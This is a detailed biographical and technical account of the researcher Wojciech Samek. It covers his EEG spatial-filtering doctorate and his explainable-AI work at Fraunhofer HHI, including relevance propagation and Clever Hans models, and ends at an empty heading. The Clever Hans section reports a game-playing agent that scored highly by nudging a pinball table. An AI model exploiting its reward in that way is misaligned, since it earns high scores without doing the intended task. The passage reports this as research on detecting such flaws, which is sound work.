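# Wojciech Samek: career and research, from the TU Berlin doctorate to head of AI at Fraunhofer HHI

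## Who Samek is, and his studies in Berlin, Edinburgh and at NASA

Wojciech Samek is a computer scientist in Berlin who works mainly on explaining the decisions of neural networks. He has also published on brain signals, on making trained networks smaller and on training one model across many devices. As of December 2026 he is professor of machine learning and communications at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and jointly heads the AI department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). His Fraunhofer HHI staff page, *Wojciech Samek*, also lists him as a Fellow of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him as a Scholar in its member profile, *Wojciech Samek*.

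TU Berlin is one of Berlin's public universities. HHI belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, a German organisation for applied research, and became known for its work in video coding and communications. BIFOLD is an AI research centre at TU Berlin, announced in January 2020.

Classifiers, neural networks and explainable AI (XAI) recur throughout Samek's career. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one or more categories. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. A large network has so many weights that nobody can tell why it made a decision just by reading them. XAI is research that tries to recover the reasons for such decisions. If a network classifies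 a photo as "rooster", an explanation might mark the red comb and wattle.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface (BCI) decodes a person's intentions from these recordings and passes them to a computer application, such as one that controls a wheelchair. In an overview of his doctoral thesis, Samek (2016) describes the technology as promising for patients with severe motor disabilities.

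The main dates of his career are these:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | Studies computer science at Humboldt University of Berlin, with periods at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh |
| 2009 | Visiting researcher at NASA Ames Research Center, California |
| 2010 | Diploma in computer science, Humboldt University |
| 2012–2013 | Short research stays at ATR International, Kyoto |
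| 2014 | Doctorate at TU Berlin, with distinction |
| 2014 | Founds the machine learning group at Fraunhofer HHI |
| By March 2021 | Heads HHI's AI department |
| 1 May 2022 | Becomes professor at TU Berlin |

### Studies and scholarships

Samek's official biographies differ on where he studied. BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* lists only Humboldt University, from 2004 to 2010. An older profile, *Wojciech Samek*, lists Humboldt, Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh for the same years. It comes from the Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference in Lausanne where he spoke in January 2019. The current HHI page also lists all three universities.

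The author note in Samek's 2016 overview lists a diploma in computer science from Humboldt in 2010, and includes Edinburgh among his "research stays", along with NASA Ames and the Japanese institute ATR. The diploma was the standard German university degree before the switch to bachelor's and master's programmes, and corresponds roughly to a master's. None of these biographies mentions a degree from either Scottish university or gives dates for his time there. Samek most likely spent part of his Berlin degree in Scotland, which would be consistent with all the accounts.

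Samek held three scholarships. The earliest dated one, from 2006, came from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a foundation that supports gifted students. (His biographies translate its name in several ways, including German Academic Scholarship Foundation and German National Merit Foundation.) His AMLD biography also lists a scholarship from Erasmus Mundus, a European Union programme for study abroad, but gives no year or host university. The biographies do not link this scholarship to his time in Scotland, though the connection would be a natural one.

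The third came from Research Training Group GRK 1589/1, a doctoral programme of the German Research Foundation (DFG). It dates from the start of his doctorate, since BIFOLD gives the year as 2010, the year of his diploma, and the 2016 author note lists him as a Ph.D. fellow of the programme. Fraunhofer HHI places it "during his studies", which could suggest his undergraduate years.

### NASA Ames, 2009

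Before finishing his diploma, Samek was a visiting researcher at NASA Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California. A conference paper, "High Speed Lunar Navigation for Crewed and Remotely Piloted Vehicles", followed in 2010 for i-SAIRAS, a symposium on AI and robotics in space. He wrote it with Liam Pedersen, Mark Allan, Vinh To, Hans Utz and Christophe Chautems. His name appears on it as Wojciech Wojcikiewicz, as it does on his other papers up to early 2011.

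Its subject was navigation for crewed and remotely driven lunar vehicles, both of which NASA was testing at the time. *Assessment of Robotic Recon for Human Exploration of the Moon* (Fong, 2009) reports a field experiment at Black Point Lava Flow in Arizona, in which a team at Ames remotely drove a rover to scout geological routes. The team used the scouting data to revise the routes, and two-man crews then travelled both the original and revised versions in the Lunar Electric Rover, a NASA prototype. The experiment is background to Samek's visit, but his biographies do not say that he took part in it.

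More detail is available on later work by four of Samek's five co-authors, who wrote *Tele-Operated Lunar Rover Navigation Using Lidar* (2012) with others but without him. Lidar measures distances with laser light. Signals from the Moon arrive late and the radio link carries little data, so a driver on Earth cannot simply steer by live video. The system maps the terrain and its hazards on board the rover and sends the most important parts of the maps first, as far as the link allows. It can also stop the rover before it hits something, without waiting for the driver.

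Pedersen and colleagues tested the later system on two NASA rovers over several kilometres, around rocks, slopes and simulated craters, with a deliberately restricted link. The rovers averaged 0.15 to 0.25 metres per second (less than one kilometre per hour), but these speeds are not results of the 2010 paper.

### Image classification with Fraunhofer FIRST

Samek's first machine learning work was on recognising what a photograph shows. He did it with the machine learning group at TU Berlin and with Fraunhofer FIRST, a Berlin computing institute. The earliest paper, on object classification, dates from 2009 and has eight authors. They include Alexander Binder and Motoaki Kawanabe, with whom Samek wrote most of his image papers, and Klaus-Robert Müller, who supervised his doctorate.

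The standard approach at the time treated an image a little like a text. A program can often identify an article's topic from word counts alone, ignoring word order. To create an equivalent of words for images, researchers took small patches from many training photos and described each patch by a list of numbers, typically with a method called SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes around a point. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar patches. The centre of each group became a "visual word", and together the centres formed the visual vocabulary.

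To describe a new photo, the program assigns each patch of the photo to the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. The classifier receives only these counts. A photo of a street might have high counts for words that correspond to wheel rims and window corners, although nobody has defined a wheel or a window for the program.

The results then depend on the vocabulary, which was usually made with k-means, the standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with provisional centres, assigns every patch to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches and repeats. Wojcikiewicz, Binder and Kawanabe (2010), in *Enhancing image classification with class-wise clustered vocabularies*, pointed out that large photo archives need more than a few thousand visual words, and that ordinary k-means cannot feasibly produce so many.

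They proposed instead to run k-means separately on the patches of each class, so that cat images, for example, yield cat words, and then to select which words to keep. Clustering each class separately reduces the computation. One pass of k-means compares every patch with every centre, so N patches and K centres require N × K comparisons. If both are split evenly among C classes, each class needs (N/C) × (K/C) comparisons, or N × K / C for all classes together. With twenty equal classes, the clustering takes a twentieth of the work.

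Clustering by class also uses information about what the photos show. Ordinary k-means groups patches only by their similarity, so details that are rare overall but typical of one class can disappear into a larger group. The two-step procedure compared favourably with ordinary k-means on the PASCAL VOC collections, a standard test for object recognition.

The same three researchers took a different approach to the same goal in *Shrinking large visual vocabularies using multi-label agglomerative information bottleneck* (2010). The technique starts with many small clusters and merges them step by step, each time choosing the merger that loses the least information about the labels. The labels again help shape the vocabulary, but here a large vocabulary is built first and then shrunk.

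### The ImageCLEF 2011 competition

Samek and his colleagues soon tested this line of work against other groups in a public competition, the photo annotation task of ImageCLEF 2011. Entrants had to label 10,000 photos with 99 categories. Some categories were concrete, such as "cat" or "vehicle", while others were matters of impression, such as "boring" or "technical". Binder, Samek and colleagues (2011) describe their entry in *The joint submission of the TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FIRST (TUBFI)*.

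The entry kept the visual words but changed how the program collected and counted them. Many systems took patches at corners, but the essential structures of a bridge are lines, so the team added patches along edges. It also let each patch count towards several words, so a patch between two words no longer had to count entirely for one of them. A word's weight is 2.4 to the power of minus its rank, so the nearest word (rank 1) gets about 0.42, the second 0.17 and the third 0.07. Words beyond rank 8 get nothing. In the team's trials, weights that fell more slowly did worse, and those that fell too slowly did not beat simple counting.

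Samek's most visible contribution was a method he had developed with Binder and Kawanabe for using classifiers of some categories to improve classifiers of others. A photo labelled "spring" must be an outdoor shot, so a good outdoor classifier should help the spring classifier. The team chose 12 general categories that its system already recognised fairly well, among them outdoor, food, sky and trees. The output of each category's classifier gave a measure of similarity between photos, which is called a kernel in machine learning. Two photos that both score high on "outdoor", for example, are alike by that measure.

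With one more kernel for general visual similarity there were 13, and for each category the method learned a weighted sum of them:

K = β₁K₁ + β₂K₂ + … + β₁₃K₁₃

The weights β could differ from category to category, so "spring" could draw on "outdoor" without affecting it in return. In older methods for learning several tasks together, influence ran both ways, and a category that the system recognised badly could worsen its results on a good one. The computation also split into a separate problem for each category, which kept it manageable.

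The team entered five runs, scored by mean average precision. For each of the 99 categories, the system ranks all the photos and scores higher the nearer the correct ones are to the top. The final score is the average over all categories, out of 100.

| Run | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TUBFI 1 | Plain average of the visual kernels | 38.27 |
| TUBFI 2 | Best set of kernels for each category | 37.15 |
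| TUBFI 5 | As TUBFI 2, with learned kernel weights as a further option | 38.33 |
| TUBFI 4 | As TUBFI 5, with help between categories as a further option | 38.85 |
| TUBFI 3 | TUBFI 1 kernels plus the tags that users had given the photos | 44.34 |

TUBFI 4 came first among the entries that used only images, and TUBFI 3 came first overall, both by small margins. The closest image-only rival, from a group listed as CAEN, used a quite different technique and scored 38.24. The closest rival using both images and tags scored 43.70.

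The table also suggests how much each ingredient helped. User tags added about 6 points, while the gain in TUBFI 4 was about 0.6. Help between categories is the likeliest source of that smaller gain, since the other image-only runs barely moved from the baseline or fell below it, and cross-validation on the training photos had favoured such help for 42 of the 99 categories. Tags alone were weak, with a best score of 34.56 in the whole competition, so they helped by adding information missing from the images.

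Binder and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure precisely what each method contributed, because in the later runs they picked a different method for each category. They also thought a score of 44 left much room for improvement. In the best run, only 31 of the 99 categories passed 0.9 on another measure, the chance that a classifier ranks a random photo in the category above a random photo outside it.

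By the time of the competition, Samek was already publishing on a different kind of data, EEG signals. At a signal processing conference in 2011, he, Kawanabe and Carmen Vidaurre presented a method for classifying EEG signals whose statistics drift during a recording. This problem became the subject of his doctorate.

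## The doctorate under Klaus-Robert Müller: reading brain signals despite noise

Samek wrote his thesis in Müller's machine learning group at TU Berlin. The group studied brain-computer interfaces with the Charité hospital and Fraunhofer FIRST in a collaboration called the Berlin Brain-Computer Interface (BBCI), whose output is listed on BBCI's *Publications* page. Krauledat's TU Berlin thesis, *Analysis of Nonstationarities in EEG Signals for Improving Brain-Computer Interface Performance* (2008), had already examined EEG signals that change over time, and Müller was one of its two reviewers.

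Samek's doctoral thesis, *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments* (2014), earned the grade summa cum laude. The German National Library's record of the thesis lists Müller, Cuntai Guan and Fabien Lotte alongside him without giving their roles. They were most likely the reviewers, since TU Berlin theses, such as Krauledat's, list their reviewers on the title page. Lotte and Guan published together in 2011 on improving Common Spatial Patterns (CSP), the method at the centre of Samek's thesis. In 2016 the journal *it – Information Technology* published Samek's overview of the thesis under the heading "Distinguished Dissertations".

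Samek also worked closely with Carmen Vidaurre of TU Berlin and Motoaki Kawanabe. Vidaurre worked with him on his first EEG method. Kawanabe, his co-author on the image papers, moved from Fraunhofer FIRST to ATR, an institute in Kyoto. Samek visited ATR in 2012 and 2013, according to his Applied ML Days profile, and his joint papers with Kawanabe from those years list ATR as Kawanabe's affiliation.

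### Common Spatial Patterns

Samek analysed brain recordings of people who imagined moving their left hand, right hand or feet. Imagining a movement weakens a rhythm in the brain area that controls that part of the body. For the left hand, this area is mainly on the right side of the brain. After a program filters the signal to roughly 8 to 30 Hz, the strength of the rhythm is the signal's variance, a measure of how widely it swings around its average. The program can therefore identify which hand a person imagined moving by comparing the variance over different brain areas.

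The difficulty is that electrodes on the scalp do not measure those places separately. Electrical activity spreads through the head, so each electrode picks up a mixture of many sources. A spatial filter tries to undo the mixing. It is a list of weights w, one for each electrode, and its output is the weighted sum of the electrode signals. CSP finds good weights for telling two imagined movements apart:

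1. The user completes a series of trials. In each one, a cue appears and the user imagines one of the movements for a few seconds.
2. For each movement, or class, the program computes an average covariance matrix, Σ1 or Σ2. The matrix contains the variance at every electrode and, for every pair of electrodes, a number for how they vary together.
3. The program solves the equation Σ1w = λΣ2w. There are as many solutions as electrodes, and each consists of a filter w and a number λ.
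4. It keeps a few filters, often six, whose λ is very large or very small.
5. A simple classifier learns to separate the classes using the logarithm of the variance of each filter's output.

The number λ is the variance of the filter's output in class 1 divided by its variance in class 2. If these variances are 1.8 and 0.2, λ is 9. A filter with λ = 1/9 is just as useful, but its output has the higher variance in class 2, so CSP ranks filters by the larger of λ and 1/λ.

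### Artifacts and drift

CSP treats its two covariance matrices as accurate, and *Divergence-based Framework for Common Spatial Patterns Algorithms* (Samek, Kawanabe and Müller, 2014) describes what goes wrong when they are misleading. One cause is artifacts, which are signals from outside the brain activity of interest. Blinks, swallowing and loose electrodes can produce far more power than the rhythm. A single bad trial can then distort the average for its class so much that CSP's best filter captures the artifact.

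The other cause is drift, which researchers call nonstationarity. Users get tired or change their strategy, and the contact between electrode and skin changes. The signal also tends to shift when users move from calibration, where they only follow cues, to controlling a cursor and seeing the result. A filter that separated the classes well in the first ten minutes may do worse later.

Some misleading signals improve classification at first. If an arrow tells the user which hand to imagine, the eyes may move slightly in its direction. CSP can pick up this eye movement because it differs between the classes, but the signal is useless once the arrow is gone. A BCI that depends on muscles may also fail the patients who need it most, since some of them cannot move. Samek later studied similar accidental cues in neural networks that he and his colleagues called Clever Hans models.

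Samek's first method for handling drift was stationary CSP. He presented it with Vidaurre and Kawanabe in 2010, still under the name Wojcikiewicz, and the full journal article followed in 2012. The method divides the recording into chunks and compares each chunk's covariance matrix with the average for its class. The difference shows in which directions the signal has become stronger or weaker. Both changes are signs of drift, so the method makes the negative parts of the difference positive before averaging over all chunks. It then adds the resulting penalty matrix to the denominator of CSP's variance ratio, so a filter that picks up a drifting direction gets a lower score.

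*Stationary Common Spatial Patterns for non-stationary EEG data* (Wojcikiewicz, Vidaurre and Kawanabe, 2010) reports the first test of the method, which improved results for 16 of 36 people, left 14 unchanged and made 6 slightly worse. Error fell by an average of 4.25 percentage points among those who improved and rose by 1.1 among those who got worse. For the person who gained most, error fell from 27% to 15% because the new filter ignored artifacts at two electrodes. A conference paper the next year, *Stationary Common Spatial Patterns* (Wojcikiewicz, Vidaurre and Kawanabe, 2011), reports that the method particularly helped people with more than 30% error, whom the field regards as unable to control a BCI.

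Turning the negative parts positive was a rule of thumb, and it can fail. Samek and colleagues published a counterexample that they had received from the developers of a competing method. In it, the variances of two electrodes stay the same from trial to trial, while the covariance between them changes from 0.05 to 0.25. A filter that mixes the electrodes will have an unstable output, so the penalty should push CSP towards using only one of them. But the penalty matrix is 0.1 times the identity matrix, which penalises every direction equally.

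Samek worked on other remedies in the same period. In *Robust common spatial filters with a maxmin approach*, Kawanabe, Samek and colleagues replaced the single estimate of each covariance matrix with a set of plausible ones and looked for the filter with the best worst-case variance ratio. By then the field had dozens of CSP variants, each with its own formula and method of solving it, which made them hard to compare or combine.

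### CSP as a comparison of distributions

The main theoretical result of Samek's doctoral work generalizes CSP. It appears in *Robust Spatial Filtering with Beta Divergence* (Samek, Blythe and colleagues, 2013), a paper for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The method treats the filtered signals of each class as a probability distribution and looks for filters that make the two distributions as different as possible.

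A divergence measures that difference. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the paper uses a symmetric version, in which the order of the two distributions does not matter. For two bell curves with mean zero and variances a and b, it is

D = ½ (a/b + b/a) − 1

D is zero if the variances are equal and grows when a/b becomes very large or very small. CSP looks for exactly these cases, so with a single filter the two methods must agree, as another researcher had already proved.

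Samek and his co-authors proved that, for any number d, the top d filters from CSP span the d-dimensional subspace in which the symmetric KL divergence between the classes is greatest, assuming that both classes follow normal distributions with mean zero. The theorem determines only this subspace, which is the set of all possible mixtures of the filters. A final rotation within it recovers the individual filters.

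The proof divides any candidate set of filters into those that favour class 1 and those that favour class 2. It then uses Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which limits how large or small the eigenvalues of a matrix can be after projection onto fewer dimensions, to show that neither group can outperform the corresponding CSP filters.

The theorem lets researchers change one part of the problem and keep the rest. They can subtract a penalty for drift, also measured as a divergence, or replace KL with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. The theorem does not improve CSP by itself, since it leads to the same filters more slowly.

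### Limiting the damage from a bad trial

The NIPS paper changes how CSP handles artifacts. Ordinary CSP averages the covariance matrices within each class before comparing the classes, so a bad trial becomes part of the average. The new method compares the first trial of class 1 with the first trial of class 2, the second with the second, and so on, then adds up the divergences, so an artifact in one trial affects only one term in the sum.

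That alone is not enough, because with KL the one bad term can be enormous. The second change is therefore to use beta divergence, which has an adjustable parameter β. As β approaches zero it becomes the KL divergence, and as β increases, outliers count for less. With β = 1 the symmetric version has a simple form. For two probability curves f and g, it is

D = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

An artifact with a huge variance flattens g almost to zero. The squared gap between the curves then comes almost entirely from f, which has not changed, so the term levels off at ∫ f(x)² dx however strong the artifact gets.

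The calculation below illustrates the difference. Its clean trial uses the variances of the informative source in the paper's simulation, and the artifacts are invented.

| Trial pair | Variance, class 1 | Variance, class 2 | KL term | Beta term (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Artifact in class 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 26.8 | 0.16 |
| Much stronger artifact | 1.8 | 10,000 | 2,777 | 0.21 |

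If the sum contains nine clean pairs and one pair with the weaker artifact, the bad pair accounts for 46% of the total with KL divergence and 6% with beta divergence, which is less than an equal share of 10%. A pair with the stronger artifact would make up almost all of the KL sum, but its beta term can never exceed about 0.21.

### The NIPS 2013 experiments

Samek and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They mixed ten sources into ten virtual electrodes. One source had a variance of 1.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other, and the remaining nine did not differ between classes. They then added artifacts at random, with a probability of up to 5% for each electrode and trial, and measured the angle between the true filter and the one each method found.

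CSP's error grew as artifacts became more common. The beta method with a very small β did even worse, because it added up the trials without reducing the weight of the bad ones. Larger values of β cut the error substantially. Splitting the data into trials therefore helps only if the bad trials are also given less weight.

The main test used EEG from 80 healthy volunteers who had never used a BCI. Each completed 75 calibration trials for each type of movement. The experimenters picked the two movements that worked best for each volunteer, who then tried to steer a cursor with them in 300 trials on the same day. Samek and his co-authors computed filters from the calibration data, using cross-validation on that data to choose β for each person from 15 values. They then measured how often the classifier was wrong on the cursor trials. They deliberately kept bad trials and electrodes in the data.

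They compared the method with ordinary CSP and two other methods. One used shrinkage, which pulls the covariance estimate towards a simpler matrix and helps when data are scarce. The other used the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), an established estimator that resists outliers.

| Comparison method | p-value for the beta method's advantage |
|---|---|
| CSP | 0.0005 |
| CSP with shrinkage | 0.0178 |
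| CSP with MCD | 0.0407 |

All three p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is strong against ordinary CSP and much weaker against the other two. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0167, and only the first result would pass.

Subject 74 improved the most. With CSP, the error rate was 48.6%, hardly better than guessing between two movements. The best CSP filter concentrated on a single electrode, FFC6, which had a strong artifact in one trial. Under KL divergence, the term for that trial was more than 1,800 times as large as the average of the others. Beta divergence reduced that trial's influence, and the error fell to 11.0%. With MCD, the error stayed above 48% at every setting, so making the covariance estimate robust is not the same as making the comparison between classes robust.

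Subject 74 shows the mechanism clearly, but such a gain was exceptional. *Tackling Noise, Artifacts and Nonstationarity in BCI with Robust Divergences* (Samek and Müller, 2015) reports averages for the same 80 people in a somewhat different set-up, with two filters and the same β for everyone. The average error was 36.3% with fixed electrodes and no spatial filter, 29.3% with CSP, and 28.3% with the beta method at its best settings. Adding a penalty for drift lowered it to 27.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from spatial filtering itself, and robustness added about one percentage point on average, though for one person the combined method cut the error from 49.3% to 26%.

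All these tests were also done offline, by reanalysing recordings of volunteers who had steered the cursor with an earlier system. People adapt to the feedback they get, so an offline gain may not carry over fully to live use. The tests did not include patients with severe motor disabilities, the group for whom Samek considered the technology promising. In 2015 Samek and Müller wrote that BCIs were still scarcely used outside laboratories, partly because they lacked robustness.

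### Drift, and learning from other people

The 2014 framework paper used the same 80 recordings to test what else the divergence approach could do. The paper's general formula rewards a difference between the classes and subtracts a penalty, and a parameter sets the balance between the two. Samek and colleagues tried several penalties, with mixed results.

A penalty for drift within the calibration session gave a small improvement over CSP (p = 0.0481) when the program computed the filters one at a time, but none when it optimised them together. According to the authors, this is because the joint version also penalises changes in the correlation between filters, which the classifier ignores. A penalty for the shift between calibration and cursor control, estimated from other people's recordings, gave an improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0938).

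A large β also has the opposite effect in a penalty. In the main comparison, it keeps the filter from focusing on an artifact, but in the penalty it makes the artifact count for less, so the filter is not penalized for using it. For subject 74, at one fixed penalty strength, the error was 45.9% with β = 0, 34.9% with β = 1, and 13.8% with a slightly negative β, which gives extreme events more weight.

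Data from other people helped more. Penalising filters whose output looked unlike other people's clearly improved on CSP (p < 0.0001). The researchers also computed filters entirely from other people's recordings, using the new user's data only to train the classifier. These filters did about as well as CSP filters based on all 75 of the user's own trials per class, and significantly better than CSP filters based on fewer than 15. This could be useful because calibration takes time and tires the user, but the classifier in this test still used the full calibration data.

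### An independent comparison

Martín-Clemente, Olias and colleagues (2018) later tested the divergence methods against CSP on other data in *Information Theoretic Approaches for Motor-Imagery BCI Systems*. They used recordings of 12 people from two public BCI competitions. Each person had imagined four movements, which gave six pairs of movements to tell apart. They ran Samek's published code unmodified, along with four other alternatives to CSP.

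None of the five was significantly more accurate than CSP overall, although some did better for particular people and movements. A single run of the divergence method took 4.67 seconds, about 2,700 times as long as CSP's 0.0017 seconds, and choosing its parameters required many runs. When the group added outliers to artificial data, all the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate. Martín-Clemente and colleagues concluded that divergence-based methods were "not yet a practical alternative to CSP", but saw room for improvement.

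The set-up may explain some of the disagreement with Samek's results. If large gains are as rare as they were among the 80 volunteers, a sample of twelve people could easily miss them. The group also optimised all the filters together, which was the weaker option for drift within a session in Samek's own tests. But its results on artificial outliers are harder to attribute to the set-up, since beta divergence was meant to resist outliers. For a typical user with reasonably clean data, the faster and simpler CSP looks like the better choice. The robust version looks most useful when CSP fails as badly as it did for subject 74.

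## Fraunhofer HHI since 2014: the AI department and the work on explaining neural networks

In 2014 Samek moved to Fraunhofer HHI, founded a machine learning group there and turned to explaining neural networks. His doctoral work had used spatial filters, whose weights researchers can plot on a map of the scalp and check by eye. Deep networks recognised images far better than older methods, but researchers could not check them this way.

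### From group to department

The group started out among HHI's video researchers. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) still listed its HHI researchers under the Department of Video Coding & Analytics. The group became its own department in 2021, the year before Fraunhofer HHI published *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022). BIFOLD called Samek head of the AI department on 24 March 2021, so the change came in the first three months of that year. BIFOLD reported at the time that HHI wanted the new department to bring more of its research on explainable AI and network compression into industry.

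The department has three groups, which Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Groups* describes as follows:

| Group | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence | Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin | Methods for showing how complex models reach their decisions |
| Applied Machine Learning | Jackie Ma | New network designs for practical tasks |
| Efficient Deep Learning | Karsten Müller | Network compression and distributed learning |

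Fraunhofer HHI's staff list has 26 people in the explainability group besides its two heads. Lapuschkin has led the group since 2021, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2024).

It is less clear who heads the whole department with Samek. His page at Fraunhofer HHI describes him as "jointly heading" it but names nobody else. The most likely candidate is Thomas Wiegand, a video coding researcher and HHI's executive director since 2014. The German staff page, *Personen und Kontakt*, lists both men as department heads. But it also lists Wiegand with Samek's phone number and Samek's title as head of the explainability group, so somebody may have copied Samek's entry by mistake. The English version, *People and Contact*, lists Wiegand only as executive director.

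### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP, the group's best-known method, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied it to both neural networks and classifiers based on visual words, the kind Samek had built for image competitions.

Sebastian Bach, the first author, now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin. The other authors are Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen of the Charité hospital, Klaus-Robert Müller and, listed last, Samek. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* credits a team led by Müller and Samek. That would fit the usual practice in this field, where the first author does most of the work and the last authors supervise it.

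LRP explains one decision at a time. It takes the network's score for a category, such as "rooster", and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share of the score, called its relevance. The shares can be plotted in colour as a heatmap of the image.

LRP's basic rule gives each input to a neuron relevance in proportion to its contribution, which is its value times its weight. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with values 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1. They contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the score is 5, and LRP splits it into 3 and 2.

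A second neuron reads the same inputs with weights 2 and 1, so its value is 2 + 2 = 4. The output is the first neuron's value plus half the second's, which gives a score of 5 + 2 = 7. In the backward pass, the first neuron receives a relevance of 5 and the second a relevance of 2. The first passes on 3 to input 1 and 2 to input 2, as before. The second passes on 1 to each, because its inputs contributed equally. Input 1 ends up with 4 and input 2 with 3, which again add up to 7.

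In general, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where xᵢ is the input's value, wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of that neuron. Each layer's relevances add up to the network's score. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, call this the conservation principle and use the method to mark the words behind a text classifier's decision.

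An older approach, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. For the single neuron above, it gives 3 and 1, which are the weights. LRP gives 3 and 2 because its results also depend on the size of the inputs. LRP explains the score the network gave, whereas sensitivity analysis would help someone who wants to change that score.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 would pass on 30 and −29. One remedy adds a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. Another remedy weights positive and negative contributions separately, and its simplest version ignores the negative ones.

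In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. For example, in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues used the ε rule near the output and separate weighting in layers closer to the input.

Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave some of these rules a mathematical basis in *Explaining Nonlinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2017). A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near a chosen point by a simple sum. The paper applies this expansion to each neuron separately, and the choice of point determines which LRP rule results. This makes the rules less arbitrary, but the heatmap still depends on which point someone chooses.

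### Testing heatmaps by removing regions

A heatmap can look convincing and still mark regions the network did not rely on. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) proposed testing heatmaps by destroying the marked regions. If the network relied on those regions, its score should fall quickly.

The researchers divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked them by relevance. They then replaced the squares with random values, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the score after each step. Their measure is the average drop from the original score over all steps, including the starting point. In an invented example, if the score falls from 10 to 6, 3 and 2, the drops are 0, 4, 7 and 8, and the average is 4.75. A worse heatmap might lower the score only to 9, 8 and 8, for an average of 1.25.

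They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and with deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back to the image. LRP heatmaps produced the largest drops on all three photo collections, which covered objects, scenes and places. Both of the other methods predate LRP, which qualifies Fraunhofer HHI's description of it as the first method for systematically explaining neural networks.

In this test, the score may fall even if the network did not need the missing region, because a photo with squares of random noise looks unlike anything the network saw in training. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that different ways of filling the removed regions can lead to contradictory rankings of explanation methods. The 2017 result is good evidence that LRP beat two older methods under one procedure,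 but LRP's developers ran the test, and the result does not establish that LRP is best in general.

### Clever Hans models

Samek and his colleagues also used LRP to check whether trained models reached correct answers for the right reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined image classifiers and programs that had learned to play Atari games, looking for behaviour like that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from the people around it.

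Their best-known case came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 photos, part of the series Samek had used in his early work. A classifier based on Fisher vectors, a refinement of visual words, recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. LRP heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier often relied on a line of text in the corner of the photo, which named the photo's source and appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

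The team then checked the explanation by editing images. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the text from the photo, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the text onto the car's picture. Test accuracy had not exposed the flaw because the test photos carried the same text.

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so the paper introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It works in four steps:

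1. LRP produces a heatmap for every image of a category.
2. The program shrinks the heatmaps to a common size.
3. A clustering algorithm groups those with a similar layout.
4. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the strategy makes sense.

For horses, some groups contained pictures where the classifier used the horse and rider, others the text, and others hurdles. SpRAy also revealed that a deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to the image borders during preparation.

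As a program learned to play Breakout, relevance shifted towards the ball and paddle, and later towards the tunnel that lets the ball bounce behind the wall of bricks. A program playing pinball hardly needed the flippers, because it moved the ball near a scoring switch and nudged the table so that the ball crossed the switch repeatedly. This earned a high score within the game's rules, but a real table would have penalized the nudging as a tilt.

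SpRAy still needs a person to recognise a bad strategy, and it works best when the cue stays in one place. A heatmap is much less useful if the cue is a slight change in brightness across the whole image.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which Samek co-wrote, presents two methods for repairing networks that rely on a misleading cue. One adds the cue to images of other categories and trains the network further, so the cue no longer predicts the answer. The other estimates how the network represents the cue internally and removes that signal without retraining. Someone must find the cue before either method can be used.

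The problem also occurs in models that learn without labels, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Samek, Müller and Montavon, describe in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (2025). Many medical and industrial systems now build on such models, so one hidden flaw can spread to several applications. The researchers found that these systems could lose considerable accuracy when the mix of images changed. A broader review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), lists medical models that rely on hospital identifiers and language models that pick up on patterns in prompts.

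### The dispute over randomisation tests

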